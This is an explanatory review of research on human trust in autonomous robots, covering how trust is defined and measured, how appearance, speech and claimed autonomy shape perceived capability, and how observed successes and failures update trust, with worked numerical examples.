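# Trust in autonomous robots: perceived capability, actual performance and human judgement

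## What is trust in a robot, and how is it measured?

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to depend on it when something is at stake and the outcome is uncertain. Researchers in human–robot interaction study how trust arises, what changes it and how well it matches the robot's actual performance. The match matters because people rarely know how often a robot fails, so they rely on what they believe it can sense, understand and do. That belief, the robot's *perceived capability*, can differ greatly from its *functional performance*, which is how well it does the task as measured by successes, errors or its safety record.

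The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty held a belief of this kind. When the ship's automated navigation system malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Lee and See open *Trust in automation* (2004) with this case and an opposite one, in which operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost part of the benefit. Although a ship's navigation system is not a robot in the everyday sense, people can make both mistakes with robots, and robot researchers took many of their concepts from work on autopilots and factory controllers.

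### Belief, trust and reliance

Lee and See define trust as the attitude that an agent, either a person or a machine, will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and that person is vulnerable. They place this attitude in a sequence borrowed from the social psychologists Ajzen and Fishbein, in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions turn into behaviour if circumstances allow. Perceived capability is a belief, and trust is an attitude. *Reliance* is the behaviour of following the robot, delegating to it or deferring to it, whatever the person says they feel.

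Trust is distinct from reliance because an operator may trust a robot and still not use it. The operator may have no time to switch it on, or may find that setting it up takes more effort than it saves. Workload and the operator's confidence in doing the job alone also affect reliance.

An older definition from management research, in Mayer, Davis and Schoorman's *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (1995), describes trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that party. Willingness is closer to an intention than to an attitude, and Lee and See prefer not to call trust an intention because workload and self-confidence also affect intentions. The disagreement is small for most purposes, since both accounts place trust between belief and action and require that the person has something to lose. McKenna, Ahmad and colleagues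 write in *A Meta-analysis of Vulnerability and Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* that robot researchers often include this vulnerability in their definition of trust but then give it little attention.

Mayer and his co-authors name three qualities that make someone seem worth trusting. *Ability* is skill within a particular domain, so a brilliant analyst may be trusted with the figures but not with an important customer. *Benevolence* is the wish to do good to the person who trusts them, apart from any profit. *Integrity* means sticking to principles which that person finds acceptable. Any of the three can be missing while the others are present, so a well-meaning mentor who doesn't know the company can still wreck a career.

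Ability, integrity and benevolence were devised to describe people. Mayer and his co-authors say that their definition applies to a party whom the truster perceives as acting with volition, an assumption that fits a warehouse cart poorly. Lee and See adapt the three terms for machines. Ability becomes *performance*, or what the machine does and has done. Integrity becomes *process*, or whether its algorithms suit the situation. Benevolence becomes *purpose*, or why the designers built the machine and whether people are using it for that. This last pair matches least closely, and researchers still disagree about whether a robot questionnaire should include benevolence.

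### Calibrated trust, overtrust and undertrust

Trust is *calibrated* when it matches how well the machine performs the task at hand. *Overtrust* is trust that exceeds that performance, and *undertrust*, which Lee and See call "distrust", is trust that falls short of it. Overtrust tends to lead to misuse, in which people rely on a machine when they should not, and undertrust tends to lead to disuse, in which they reject help that would have benefited them.

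A hypothetical delivery robot succeeds on 70 errands out of 100. Ana expects it to succeed on 95, and Ben expects 40. The following times are invented, but they make the two errors easy to compare. Doing an errand by hand takes ten minutes. Checking on the robot's progress takes three minutes. If the check catches a failure, someone has to find the parcel and deliver it, which takes another fifteen minutes. A failure that nobody notices adds forty minutes.

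| Successes per 100 errands | All by hand | Robot, with checks | Robot, never checked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95 (Ana's expectation) | 1,000 min | 375 min | 200 min |
| 70 (the robot's record) | 1,000 min | 750 min | 1,200 min |
| 40 (Ben's expectation) | 1,000 min | 1,200 min | 2,400 min |

Ana estimates that checking would waste time, so she never checks. She expects five failures and gets thirty. Her hundred errands take 1,200 minutes, which is 450 more than with checks and 200 more than without a robot. Ben calculates that even with checks, using the robot would take him longer than walking, so he leaves it in its dock. He spends 1,000 minutes on errands that would have taken 750 with the robot and checks. Both make sensible decisions based on wrong estimates. Ana will eventually encounter the failures, but Ben never sends the robot out, so he sees nothing that might change his mind.

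A single success rate can also mislead. Suppose the robot succeeds on 57 of 60 indoor errands and 13 of 40 outdoor ones, which still makes 70 in total. Ana's 95 per cent is now correct indoors but much too high outdoors. A user who expects 70 per cent everywhere is right on average, but underestimates the robot indoors and overestimates it outdoors. Lee and See call the missing quality *specificity*, meaning that trust should follow the particular function and moment, not just the machine as a whole. They also ask for good *resolution*, meaning that a large change in what the machine can do should produce a similarly large change in trust. Someone whose trust barely changes when a robot goes from dreadful to excellent has poor resolution, even if their level of trust is right at some point along the way.

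### Asking people and watching them

Researchers cannot observe trust directly, so they infer it, mostly from questionnaire answers or behaviour, though a few also record physiological signals. *Measurement of Trust in Automation* (Kohn, de Visser and colleagues, 2021) sorts these methods by the part of Mayer's model of trust that each one measures. Questionnaires measure a person's beliefs about the machine's qualities, their general readiness to trust and, less precisely, the trust itself. Behaviour shows the risk a person takes, which depends on trust and other factors.

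Questionnaires are easy to administer, and there are many of them. Of the articles reviewed in *Trust and Trustworthiness from Human-Centered Perspective in HRI* (2025), 26.5% used questions that the researchers had written for their own application, and only 23.5% combined several kinds of measure. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, found similar variation in 47 studies of older adults and assistive robots. Researchers used a validated questionnaire in 24 of these studies and wrote their own questions in 18. Several of the validated questionnaires were built to measure acceptance of a technology, which the researchers used as a stand-in for trust, so two studies that both report "trust" may have measured different things.

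Ana's expectation of 95 can be compared with the robot's 70, but a rating of five on a seven-point scale cannot be compared with the robot's performance. Most questionnaires can therefore show that one group trusts a robot more than another, but not whether either group trusts it too much. One common instrument, the Trust Perception Scale-HRI, comes closer because respondents estimate what percentage of the time the robot will, for example, malfunction. Their answers can be compared with the robot's record, but they measure perceived capability as much as trust.

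Trust ratings can also stay the same while behaviour changes. In *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation*, participants gave an answer, saw a recommendation from an automated aid and then answered again. The aid became more reliable over the session for one group and less reliable for the other. Participants' dependence on the aid rose or fell with its reliability, but their trust ratings did not change in either group. Someone looking only at the ratings would have concluded that participants had not noticed the change. An earlier experiment had found that ratings did respond to reliability. The later researchers suspect that their own design explains the difference, because people who commit to an answer first may judge the advice against their own performance. Questionnaires are also limited because people usually fill them in afterwards, from memory.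 For this reason, *Trust in Autonomous Human--Robot Collaboration* (2026) interprets its trust scales alongside behaviour.

Behavioural measures range from crude to quite fine. At the crude end, Gul and colleagues describe a study in which older adults had to get out of a room against the clock with a robot giving instructions. The researchers counted following the instructions as trust and not following them as its absence. A finer measure is the *weight of advice*, which Love, Gronau and colleagues (2024), in *In human–machine trust, humans rely on a simple averaging strategy*, set out for a task in which people estimate the mix of blue and orange in a display. If *A* is a person's first estimate, *R* the machine's recommendation and *B* the person's second estimate, then

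weight of advice = (*B* − *A*) / (*R* − *A*).

Weight of advice measures how far a person moves from their first estimate towards the machine's. Someone who first says 40% blue, hears 60% and settles on 46% has moved 6 of the 20 points, which gives a weight of 0.3. Zero means ignoring the machine and one means adopting its answer. Studies of this type typically report an average of about 0.3, but that average can also come from people who ignore the advice on 70% of trials and adopt it fully on the rest. But in the experiment by Love and colleagues, with 89 participants and many trials for each, the most common pattern was simple averaging.

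Whether 0.3 is too low depends on whether the person or the machine is more accurate, which the measure alone doesn't show. Love and colleagues cite an older experiment in which people searched photographs for a camouflaged soldier with help from a decision aid. The aid was more accurate than they were, but they still preferred their own judgement. The experimenters could identify this as undertrust only because they knew both error rates.

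Measuring people's behaviour does not show the reason for it. Mayer and his co-authors describe an employee who cooperates with a colleague he does not trust, because a powerful manager would punish any betrayal. A nurse may send medicines by robot because the hospital no longer employs porters. Taking part in an experiment can also affect behaviour. Gul and colleagues mention one in which people followed a robot partly out of enthusiasm for taking part, and partly because they saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. People in the emergency experiments, who followed robots that had just made mistakes, may also have had reasons other than trust.

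Love and colleagues cite one study in which people's reported trust was strongly related to their behaviour, and others in which the two diverged. In one of these, people answered comprehension questions with help from a conversational program, and their reported trust differed so much from their use of the program that the researchers coined the phrase "trust reliance paradox". Love and colleagues prefer to measure behaviour, because a radiographer's diagnosis matters more to the patient than the radiographer's opinion of the software. That seems right for predicting harm, but asking people is almost the only way to find out why they over-rely on a machine, and hence what might help.

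### Do the questions fit a robot?

The most carefully developed questionnaire is the Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust, or MDMT, which Malle and Ullman describe in *Measuring Human-Robot Trust with the MDMT (Multi-Dimensional Measure of Trust)* (2023). They began by assuming two kinds of trust, one about capacity and one about moral character, and asked people to place 62 words between them. The answers suggested four dimensions. In a later study, 92 people sorted 41 trust-related terms into their own groups, and 74% of them made four or more, although fewer would have been less work. Their labels for the groups matched the four earlier dimensions plus benevolence. The current version has twenty items. *Tactile interaction with social robots influences attitudes and behaviour* (2024) used it with Nao, a humanoid robot 58 cm tall.

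| Kind of trust | Subscale | Items |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | Reliable | reliable, predictable, dependable, consistent |
| Performance | Competent | competent, skilled, capable, meticulous |
| Moral | Ethical | ethical, principled, moral, has integrity |
| Moral | Transparent | transparent, genuine, sincere, candid |
| Moral | Benevolent | benevolent, kind, considerate, has goodwill |

Respondents can mark any item "Does Not Fit". Researchers can also drop whole subscales, and Malle and Ullman suggest that the performance half may be enough for a self-driving car. They acknowledge that the main weakness is overlap between the five subscales. Scores on them correlate highly, often above 0.5, and statistical analysis usually finds only two factors. People distinguish five kinds of trust when they sort words, but when they rate an actual robot they may mostly be judging whether it is good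 at its job and whether it has good character. Ullman's doctoral research provides some evidence for the finer division. When people learned that a robot or person had been kind, their benevolence ratings changed more than their other ratings.

Some people think that words such as "principled" don't apply to robots. In *Can You Trust Your Trust Measure?*, Chita-Tegmark, Law and colleagues (2021) described a non-humanoid guide robot to 78 people and let them mark questionnaire items as not applicable to robots in general. The average participant marked 34.3% of the items about sincerity and ethics from an earlier version of the MDMT, compared with 6.7% of the items about capability and reliability. Participants marked "principled" most often, with 46.6% saying it did not apply.

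In Chita-Tegmark and colleagues' second study, respondents judged 19.4% of the moral items inapplicable to the same guide robot, but only 4.0% inapplicable to a humanoid that promised not to sabotage its opponent in a computer game and then did. People evidently hold no firm view about which words apply to robots. Overall trust scores did not change when respondents had no way to opt out, but the scores are hard to interpret. One participant could not see how a robot could be disingenuous, and people who reasoned this way tended to agree strongly that the robot was genuine. Others thought that robots have no feelings and gave low marks. The items that many people found inapplicable also drew more answers of "neither disagree nor agree", so a middling score may mean that the respondent had moderate trust or that the question made no sense to them. Chita-Tegmark and colleagues would keep the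 moral items and always let respondents decline them.

Prahl (2025), in *Mortal vs. Machine*, presents a questionnaire designed to score a human forklift driver and a robotic forklift on identical items. It has ten items, five each for ability and *value congruence*. Ability covers competence and reliability. Value congruence, which replaces integrity, is the belief that the robot weighs its priorities as the respondent would. Prahl illustrates it with a drug-dispensing robot on a children's ward that gets every dose right but puts speed ahead of quiet and keeps waking the patients. The nurses override the robot even though they do not doubt its ability, so a scale that measured only ability would miss the problem.

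Prahl leaves benevolence out of the scale because current robots cannot have genuine goodwill and because respondents often reject questions about it. On this view, people who warm to a polite robot are judging the designers and organisations behind it. Both reasons are weaker than they look. Prahl cites Chita-Tegmark and colleagues as showing that respondents rejected nearly half of all such items, but their study found that nearly half of the respondents rejected the few least accepted items, and far fewer did so when the robot was a talking humanoid. Also, a trust questionnaire measures what people believe about a robot, and they can believe that it means well whether or not it does. Leaving out benevolence matters little for a forklift, but for a companion robot in an old person's home it could hide the belief that leads to overtrust. Prahl does allow researchers to add such questions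 where the setting calls for them. The scale comes with no new data, its validation is unfinished, and one of its value-congruence items is still about whether the robot "is fair" in its dealings with others.

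## How do people judge a robot's ability before they have seen it work?

In the delivery example, Ana and Ben had very different expectations of a robot that neither had yet sent out. Most people who meet a robot for the first time have no more evidence than Ana and Ben did. They judge its ability from its body, its speech if it talks, films they remember about robots, and what they have been told about this one, which they may believe or doubt. *Warning*, a paper on robot design, uses the term *expectation discrepancy* for the gap between such an estimate and the robot's real ability.

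### Body shape

People use a robot's appearance as a mental shortcut for judging what it can do. Haring, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *FFAB*, named this the *form-function attribution bias*. In *Robots as Mental Well-being Coaches*, Axelsson (2022) asked people what form a robot coach should take. They said they would expect conversation from Pepper, a humanoid robot, but would not expect a robotic dog to speak, although both kinds of robot can run the same speech software.

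*Elements of Robot Morphology* (2026) describes the bias as a tendency to overestimate a robot's ability, and overestimates get most of the attention. The same shortcut can also produce underestimates. If a robotic dog could understand speech but its owner assumed it couldn't, the owner might never talk to it and would be unlikely to discover the mistake.

Inferring one ability from another works well enough with people. Malle, Fischer and colleagues point out in *Trust and the Discrepancy Between Expectations and Actual Capabilities of Social Robots* that human abilities come in bundles. Anyone who can ask "How are you?" can also understand the answer, but a robot may play the greeting without having any speech recognition. A robot that tutors a child may be unable to recognise that the child is choking on a toy. People find it hard to imagine a being with one advanced skill and none of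 the simpler ones beneath it, so when they see the advanced skill they assume the robot has the simpler ones too. Malle and colleagues call these assumptions *expanded inferences* and doubt that a manual can prevent them, because people have made the same inferences about each other all their lives.

Different parts of a robot's body suggest different abilities. According to Malle and colleagues, a torso, arms and fingers lead people to infer that a robot can perceive, learn, act and communicate. Skin, eyelashes and clothes suggest feelings and a sense of right and wrong, and eyes suggest sight. In *Using Design Metaphors to Understand User Expectations of Socially Interactive Robot Embodiments* (2022), participants saw only pictures of robots, up to five each, and rated how well each robot could see and hear, move around and handle objects. These ratings measure perceived capability directly,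 but not whether anyone would act on it.

### Speed, speech and a dropped meal

Cha, Dragan and Srinivasa (2015), in *Perceived Robot Capability*, tested several cues separately. They filmed a robot fetching a microwave meal from a kitchen while an actor washed dishes nearby, and showed the videos to people online. On a scale from one to seven, viewers rated how strongly they agreed that the robot could do physical jobs, such as laundry or caring for a child, and social ones, such as understanding emotions. The robot did none of these things in the videos, so the ratings measure how far people generalised from one small errand.

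In the first experiment, the robot took 2.3 minutes in one video and half that in the other. The researchers considered the faster pace well beyond what robots of the time could manage. Viewers noticed the difference but gave the fast robot only slightly higher ratings for physical tasks. Some said it was still too slow, and others said speed had no bearing on whether it could do other jobs.

This experiment is too small to establish whether speed has an effect. The researchers recruited 20 people and report 14 after exclusions, but the figures for their statistical test correspond to 26 participants. They also set out to show that the two ratings differed by less than 0.3 points, but the averages in their chart differ by 0.34. Speed may well have a modest effect that they could not measure properly.

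The second experiment was larger, with 225 recruits, of whom 186 passed the checks. In half of its eight videos the robot carried the meal away, and in the other half it dropped the meal on the floor and left without mentioning it. The robot either stayed silent, gave a warning about its own movements ("Be careful, I'm going to move backwards"), chatted with the actor about a basketball game, or gave the warning and chatted. Each viewer saw two videos, rated both robots and chose the more capable one for each job.

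| Comparison | Physical tasks (1–7) | Social tasks (1–7) |
|---|---|---|
| Fast v. slow (first experiment) | 4.00 v. 3.66 | no significant difference |
| Success v. dropped meal | 5.30 v. 4.04 | no significant difference |
| Speech v. silence | 4.74 v. 4.35 | 4.92 v. 2.02 |

Seeing the robot succeed had the largest effect on its physical ratings, which is reassuring. Speech had a very large effect on the social ratings, which is fairly reasonable because a silent robot gives no sign of social skill. Surprisingly, speech also raised the physical ratings by 0.39 points, less than a third of the effect of success, even though an interest in basketball has no bearing on the ability to carry a meal. Viewers chose the talking robot as the more physically capable one 60% of the time.

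The kind of speech also seemed to matter. When the robot succeeded, its average physical rating was 5.59 with small talk and 5.18 with warnings. When it dropped the meal, the order reversed, to 3.93 with small talk and 4.14 with warnings. The interaction was not statistically significant, so the reversal may be noise. Some viewers said that a robot that could chat ought to have noticed its own blunder, and others that the warnings had "revealed its limitations". Their comments make it plausible that fluent speech raises expectations and so makes a failure look worse. Several viewers also found the warnings tiresome, which would matter in a real kitchen.

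Cha and colleagues' results all come from ratings and forced choices by people who watched short videos and never had to rely on the robot. The study also dates from a time when fluent conversation was hard to build. A language model can now give this ability to almost any robot with a microphone and a speaker, even one that regularly drops objects.

### What people hear about a robot

People also form expectations of robots from the media. Cha and colleagues note that most knowledge of robots comes from popular culture, and Malle and colleagues say that the news media often exaggerate what robots can do. A robot's role can raise expectations too. Malle and colleagues mention a study in which people were willing to unlock a university dormitory for a talking robot that appeared to be delivering food. Manufacturers can also raise expectations through the names they choose, as they do with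 driving systems.

In *Judging a bot by its cover*, Paepcke and Takayama (2010) gave 24 participants descriptions meant to set either high or low expectations of a robot pet. Each participant then interacted with one of two robots, the dinosaur Pleo or the dog AIBO. The descriptions changed what participants initially believed the robot could do.

Paepcke and Takayama found that people who expected less of a robot were less disappointed by it. Two familiar ideas from psychology had predicted the opposite. Under a self-fulfilling prophecy, people who expect a capable robot treat it in ways that improve its performance. Under confirmation bias, they notice its successes and overlook its failures. The study had only about six people for each combination of robot and description, and participants reported their own beliefs and disappointment, so the finding needed support from other evidence.

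Laurel Riek of the University of California San Diego asked people to hang a large banner together with a mobile robot. She had programmed the robot to make mistakes, such as dropping its end of the banner, and warned only some participants that it might malfunction. UC Santa Cruz's *robotic etiquette* reports that the warned participants recovered from the errors more quickly.

Lower expectations are not always better. Dennler, Ruan and colleagues warn in *MUFaSAA Dataset* that if designers set expectations too low, people will expect the robot to be useless. A customer who expects little of a robot can choose not to buy it, whereas participants in an experiment have to deal with it whatever they expect.

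### The same behaviour from a different source

In most of these comparisons, the robots differed or people knew different things about their faults. A cleaner test keeps the behaviour identical and changes only people's beliefs about its source. Zonca, Folsø and Sciutti (2021), in *Social influence under uncertainty in interaction with peers, robots and computers*, did this with a length-judging task. Two red dots flashed one after the other on a horizontal line, and the participant touched the screen to reproduce the distance between them. The participant then saw a partner's estimate and could choose a final answer anywhere between the two estimates. Each participant did this 66 times.

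Of the 75 participants, 25 believed their partner was another person in a neighbouring room, 25 believed it was a computer, and 25 believed it was iCub, a humanoid robot. The same algorithm actually produced the partner's estimates in all three groups. Participants never learned whether any answer was right, so they had little to go on except their beliefs about the partner and how often it agreed with them.

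The researchers measured the weight of advice, where one means adopting the partner's answer. It averaged 0.35 for the robot, 0.26 for the computer and 0.23 for the person. This measure reflects participants' decisions, and their ratings alone would not have revealed the effect. When asked afterwards how accurate the partner had been, the robot group gave it 6.2 out of ten and the other two groups gave 5.5, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

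The gap was widest at the start, as one would expect if it came from prior belief. On the fitted trend, the weight given to the robot's advice fell from about 0.36 on the first trial to 0.34 on the last, while the person's rose from 0.21 to 0.25 and the computer's from 0.24 to 0.28. The first trial may have been especially important. Participants whose first estimate was far from the robot's went on to give its advice considerable weight, while those who began with a large disagreement with a person or a computer tended to discount that partner from then on. Zonca and colleagues think that people blamed themselves for disagreeing with a robot but blamed the partner when it was a person or a computer. The first-trial analysis splits groups of 25 in half, though, and a similar split by average disagreement over the whole session gave no significant result.

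The partner's estimates were off by about 10% of the true length, and the participants' own by about 20%. To get the most accurate final answer, participants should have given the partner well over half the weight, but on average no group came close. People who thought they were working with a robot came closest of the three groups, so their greater reliance on the partner was not overtrust. With a partner worse than themselves, the same assumption about a robot's ability would have made their answers less accurate.

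A more serious problem with the comparison is that only the robot group met their partner beforehand. iCub turned to greet them, followed their faces with its gaze, told them they would play a game together and reached towards a tablet like the one they would use. An experimenter controlled the timing of these actions. These participants had watched a machine that seemed able to see and point, whereas the computer group knew only that a computer would produce the answers. The extra 0.09 may come from that meeting as much as from any general belief about robots. Some of the data also came from two earlier studies.

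Social habits may have affected the low weight participants gave to a human partner's advice, whatever they thought of its quality. Participants believed that their partner would see their final answers. The weight they gave to advice from the robot or the computer was related to how accurate they thought it was, but there was no clear relation for those with a human partner. Zonca and colleagues caution that the order of the three partners could change for tasks that call for empathy or moral judgement, where people may expect less of a robot.

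*Effects of Perceived Robot Autonomy and Personal Differences on Trust* (Fallahi, Holthaus and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on perceived autonomy, the belief that a robot is acting without a person controlling it. The 33 participants visited a house where a Pepper robot asked them to show identification, fill a cat's bowl, play sudoku and dance. An operator controlled Pepper for every participant, but the experimenters told 16 of them that it was acting independently. They told the other 17 that a person was operating it, showed them the control room and had the operator come in to check the robot before each task.

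The two groups behaved similarly. Most people in each group showed their identification, filled the bowl and played sudoku, and just under half danced. On the MDMT trust questionnaire, the group who believed Pepper was autonomous rated it as more sincere than the other group did (6.36 versus 5.16). Ratings of its capability, reliability and ethics did not differ significantly, and neither did ratings of its warmth, its competence or the discomfort it caused.

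The difference in sincerity ratings is fragile, though plausible, since someone who knows that an operator controls what Pepper says may find it odd to call Pepper sincere. Fallahi and colleagues made 12 comparisons of behaviour and ratings between the groups, and the sincerity comparison had a *p*-value of 0.04. If there were no real differences and the comparisons were independent, the chance of at least one result below 0.05 would be about 46%. The groups also differed in conscientiousness before they met the robot.

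The null results are also tentative, because 33 people are too few to reveal anything but a large effect. The "autonomous" Pepper scored 0.75 points higher on capability, a difference that might have been statistically significant in a larger study. The experiment does make it unlikely that a few words about autonomy greatly change how people treat a robot they can watch for themselves. Zonca and colleagues' participants could see only a mark on a line, which may be why the partner's identity had more influence on them.

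### Does it help to look human?

Malle and colleagues cite studies in which people took advice from humanoid robots, relied on them and complied with their requests more than they did with mechanical robots. Such findings are the usual reason for thinking that a human appearance raises trust. The length-judging experiment only partly supports this idea. iCub influenced people more than a faceless computer did, but it also influenced them more than a human being did. If resemblance to people were the main cause, the human being should have had the most influence.

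The wider evidence is also open to doubt. People tend to attribute more mental capacities to robots that look more human, but *The Influence of Human-like Appearance on Expected Robot Explanations* (2025) cautions that the relationship may not be linear. Many of the studies also ask people directly whether a robot has a mind, and people's considered answers may differ from how they react to the robot in the moment.

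In *Humans vs. Robots*, Merwin, Hammack and colleagues (2026) recorded both reactions and answers. They showed 106 people, mostly young women at one American university, videos of a hand pointing at one of two toy boxes. Each participant saw only one kind of hand: a human one, a five-fingered robotic one or a three-digit robotic gripper, all in the same green covering. The hand then disappeared, leaving only the boxes on the screen for three seconds before a feathered wand popped out of one of them. An eye tracker measured where participants looked during those three seconds, because anyone who had taken the pointing as information should have looked longer at the box it indicated.

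| Hand | Time on indicated box v. other box | Human likeness (1–5) | Likability (1–5) | Intelligence (1–5) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 496 v. 338 ms | 3.1 | 2.9 | 3.3 | 3.5 |
| Humanoid | 359 v. 209 ms | 2.1 | 3.1 | 3.1 | 3.9 |
| Gripper | 435 v. 359 ms | 2.1 | 2.7 | 2.9 | 3.4 |

Participants used the pointing of the human and humanoid hands to anticipate the wand. For the gripper, the difference between the boxes was small enough to be due to chance. Trust ratings followed a different pattern, with people trusting the humanoid hand slightly more than the human one. How likable and intelligent people found a hand best predicted their trust in it. After accounting for those ratings, Merwin and colleagues found that human likeness did not predict trust. They also detected no relation between how much people said they trusted a hand and how much their eyes followed its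 pointing.

The evidence on trust consists only of ratings, all given by the same people in one sitting. A good overall impression could raise ratings of likability, intelligence and trust together, so these ratings don't show that making a robot more likable would make people trust it more. The human-likeness scale is also a little suspect here, since a human hand scored only 3.1 out of 5 on it.

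*Disambiguating Anthropomorphism and Anthropomimesis in Human-Robot Interaction* (2026) distinguishes *anthropomorphism*, the human likeness that people perceive in a robot, from *anthropomimesis*, the human likeness that designers build into it. The two robotic hands clearly differed in their designed human likeness, yet participants rated them as equally human-like. Even so, participants' eyes followed only one of the hands. Perceived human likeness may therefore matter little for trust ratings, while a robot's physical shape still affects what people do.

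Even that effect may have little to do with how human the hand seemed. The gripper could not extend one finger, so it pointed with its whole hand, and participants may simply have found the gesture less clear. They lost nothing by ignoring it, because all three hands pointed wrongly half the time. Nothing was at stake either, whereas people following a humanoid robot out of a burning building could be hurt. In earlier studies that Merwin and colleagues review, where the task was to pick up an object and put it somewhere else, people correctly understood pointing by robots with no human features, and a plain robotic arm with a pointer was enough to guide them.

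## How far does a robot's actual performance change trust?

Once people have watched a robot work, they can judge it by more than its looks and reputation. Their trust can become calibrated only if the robot's successes and failures change it, and soldiers' accounts suggest that they do. *A Meta-Analysis of Factors Affecting Trust in Human-Robot Interaction* (Hancock, Billings and colleagues, 2011) describes a bomb-disposal unit that named its robot Sgt. Talon, promoted it and gave it Purple Hearts for its work. The paper also describes an armed robot that went to Iraq in 2007 but that soldiers never used in the field, because malfunctions had made it move unexpectedly.

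Hancock and colleagues gathered 29 studies of trust in robots from 1996 to 2010. They could calculate correlations from 10 of them and differences between experimental groups from 11. The average correlation with trust was 0.26 across all factors and 0.34 for the robot's performance, such as its reliability or false alarm rate. The correlations for the environment (0.11) and the person's own characteristics (0.09) were too small to distinguish from zero.

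A correlation of 0.34 means that differences in performance were associated with only about 12% of the variation in trust, although performance was the strongest influence found. The experimental comparisons gave an average difference of 0.71 standard deviations, which is fairly large, but this figure combines every kind of influence. The ranking of influences also depends on what researchers chose to vary. An experimenter can easily make one robot fail much more often than another, but the participants in a single study are often similar people. A characteristic that hardly varies among them is unlikely to correlate strongly with trust.

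A decade later, Hancock, Kessler and colleagues (2021), in *Evolving Trust in Robots*, repeated the analysis with newer studies and found significant influences in all three categories, including the human one, so the person matters more than the first analysis suggested. McKenna and colleagues conclude from their own meta-analysis that researchers who want to build trust should improve performance where users are unsure how reliable the robot will be. However, their model comparing kinds of vulnerability was not statistically significant, so the meta-analysis is weak evidence that performance matters more in those situations.

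In *Can Robots Earn Our Trust the Same Way Humans Do?*, Christoforakos, Gallucci and colleagues (2021) tested how a robot's performance affects trust. They showed 155 people a one-minute video of the robot Pepper playing a shell game, in which a player hides an object under one of three shells and shuffles them. Pepper found the object three times out of four in some videos and once out of four in the others. Viewers then rated how much faith they would have in its decisions and how trustworthy it was.

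| Rating | Right 3 times in 4 | Right once in 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Perceived competence (1–7) | 4.18 | 2.90 |
| Faith in its decisions (1–7) | 3.03 | 2.10 |
| Trustworthiness (1–5) | 3.23 | 2.70 |

Four rounds are not much evidence of a robot's ability, since one that guessed blindly would get at least three right about one time in nine. Yet viewers' faith in the two robots differed by about 0.8 standard deviations. They still rated the better player below the middle of the faith scale, so they did not put much faith in either robot.

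Christoforakos and colleagues calculated that perceived competence accounted for 0.35 points of the 0.93-point difference in faith and all of the difference in trustworthiness. This is consistent with performance changing trust by first changing what people think the robot can do. But viewers gave all the ratings in one questionnaire, so trust may also have influenced their ratings of competence. Some of the videos also gave Pepper a name, a voice and gestures. These had no bearing on its skill at the game, but they raised its perceived competence from 3.35 to 3.79. They did not significantly change either trust rating.

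Success also makes people more willing to give a robot more work. In *The Role of Robot Competence, Autonomy, and Personality on Trust Formation*, Cantucci, Marini and Falcone (2025) had 373 Italian adults use a web page to direct a small humanoid robot as it built a tower of blocks. The robot finished the tower for some participants and failed for others. Those who saw it succeed had more confidence in its ability, felt more warmly towards it and were more willing to give it a new task. A friendly manner affected only how warmly participants felt. They saw the robot only in recorded video clips, so they risked nothing by delegating to it.

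### Trust as a running count

These experiments show that a better robot earns more trust, but not whether trust changes by the right amount. Answering that requires some account of how a person should combine new evidence with an existing belief. Xie, Bodala and colleagues (2019), in *Robot Capability and Intention in Trust-based Decisions across Tasks*, treat trust as a hidden quantity that summarises a person's past experience with a robot. In the simplest mathematical version, the summary consists of a count of successes, *a*, and a count of failures, *b*:

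expected success = *a* / (*a* + *b*).

People already believe something about a robot before they watch it work, so the counts of successes (*a*) and failures (*b*) don't start at zero. Suppose Carla starts with *a* = 8 and *b* = 2. She expects the robot to succeed 80% of the time, and she holds this belief as firmly as if she had already watched ten tasks. Dan starts with *a* = 2 and *b* = 2, so he expects 50%, as firmly as if he had watched four tasks. Each success they see adds one to *a*, and each failure adds one to *b*. Statisticians call this Bayesian updating with a beta prior. The result is an estimate of perceived capability, not of trust.

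Carla and Dan now watch a robot that succeeds exactly half the time. After five successes and five failures, Carla's counts are 13 and 7, which gives 13/20, or 0.65. The last two columns of the table show what happens if each failure adds two to *b*.

| Evidence seen | Carla | Dan | Carla, failures doubled | Dan, failures doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| 5 successes, 5 failures | 0.65 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.37 |
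| 50 successes, 50 failures | 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.36 | 0.34 |

With ordinary counting, Carla's overestimate shrinks from 30 percentage points to 15 after ten tasks and to 3 after a hundred. First impressions can therefore matter a lot to a hotel guest who meets a robot once, but very little to a porter who works with it every day, if the porter sees the results.

After ten tasks, Carla's estimate is nearly right, but only because counting failures double happens to cancel her other error. With more evidence, her estimate keeps falling towards one third and never returns to one half. The distortion is smaller for better robots. In the long run, someone who counts failures double will expect 54% from a robot that succeeds 70% of the time, and 90% from one that succeeds 95% of the time.

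The harm a failure could do belongs in the decision about whether to check on the robot. Inflating the number of failures as well might seem prudent, but it counts the same harm twice.

### Comparing the count with real ratings

Failures usually lower trust more than successes raise it, according to research reviewed by Kox, van den Boogaard and colleagues (2024) in *The Journey or the Destination*. They relate this to loss aversion, the tendency to feel a loss more strongly than an equal gain. The running count may explain at least some of the difference more simply. Someone who already expects the robot to succeed learns little when it does, but a failure surprises them and changes their estimate more.

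*Impact of Robot Facial-Audio Expressions on Human Robot Trust Dynamics* (Naderi, Shojaei and colleagues, 2025) reports an experiment in which 30 students at Virginia Tech built a small foam-brick wall while a four-legged robot fetched materials. Their average trust in the robot, on a scale from 0 to 100, was 65.3 before they worked with it. It rose to 76.5 after a successful delivery and fell to 57.0 after a failed one. The 19.5-point loss was about 1.7 times the 11.2-point gain.

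If the starting score represents an expected success rate of 0.653, a prior belief with the weight of about two observed tasks reproduces the rise to 76.5. Counting the failure once then predicts a fall to 57.8, less than a point from the students' actual average. The fall can therefore be explained without assuming that anyone gave failures extra weight. This is only one successful prediction from one small group, and the happy face the robot displayed after its success may have contributed to the rise. Still, it shows that a larger drop after failure isn't enough to establish a bias against failing robots.

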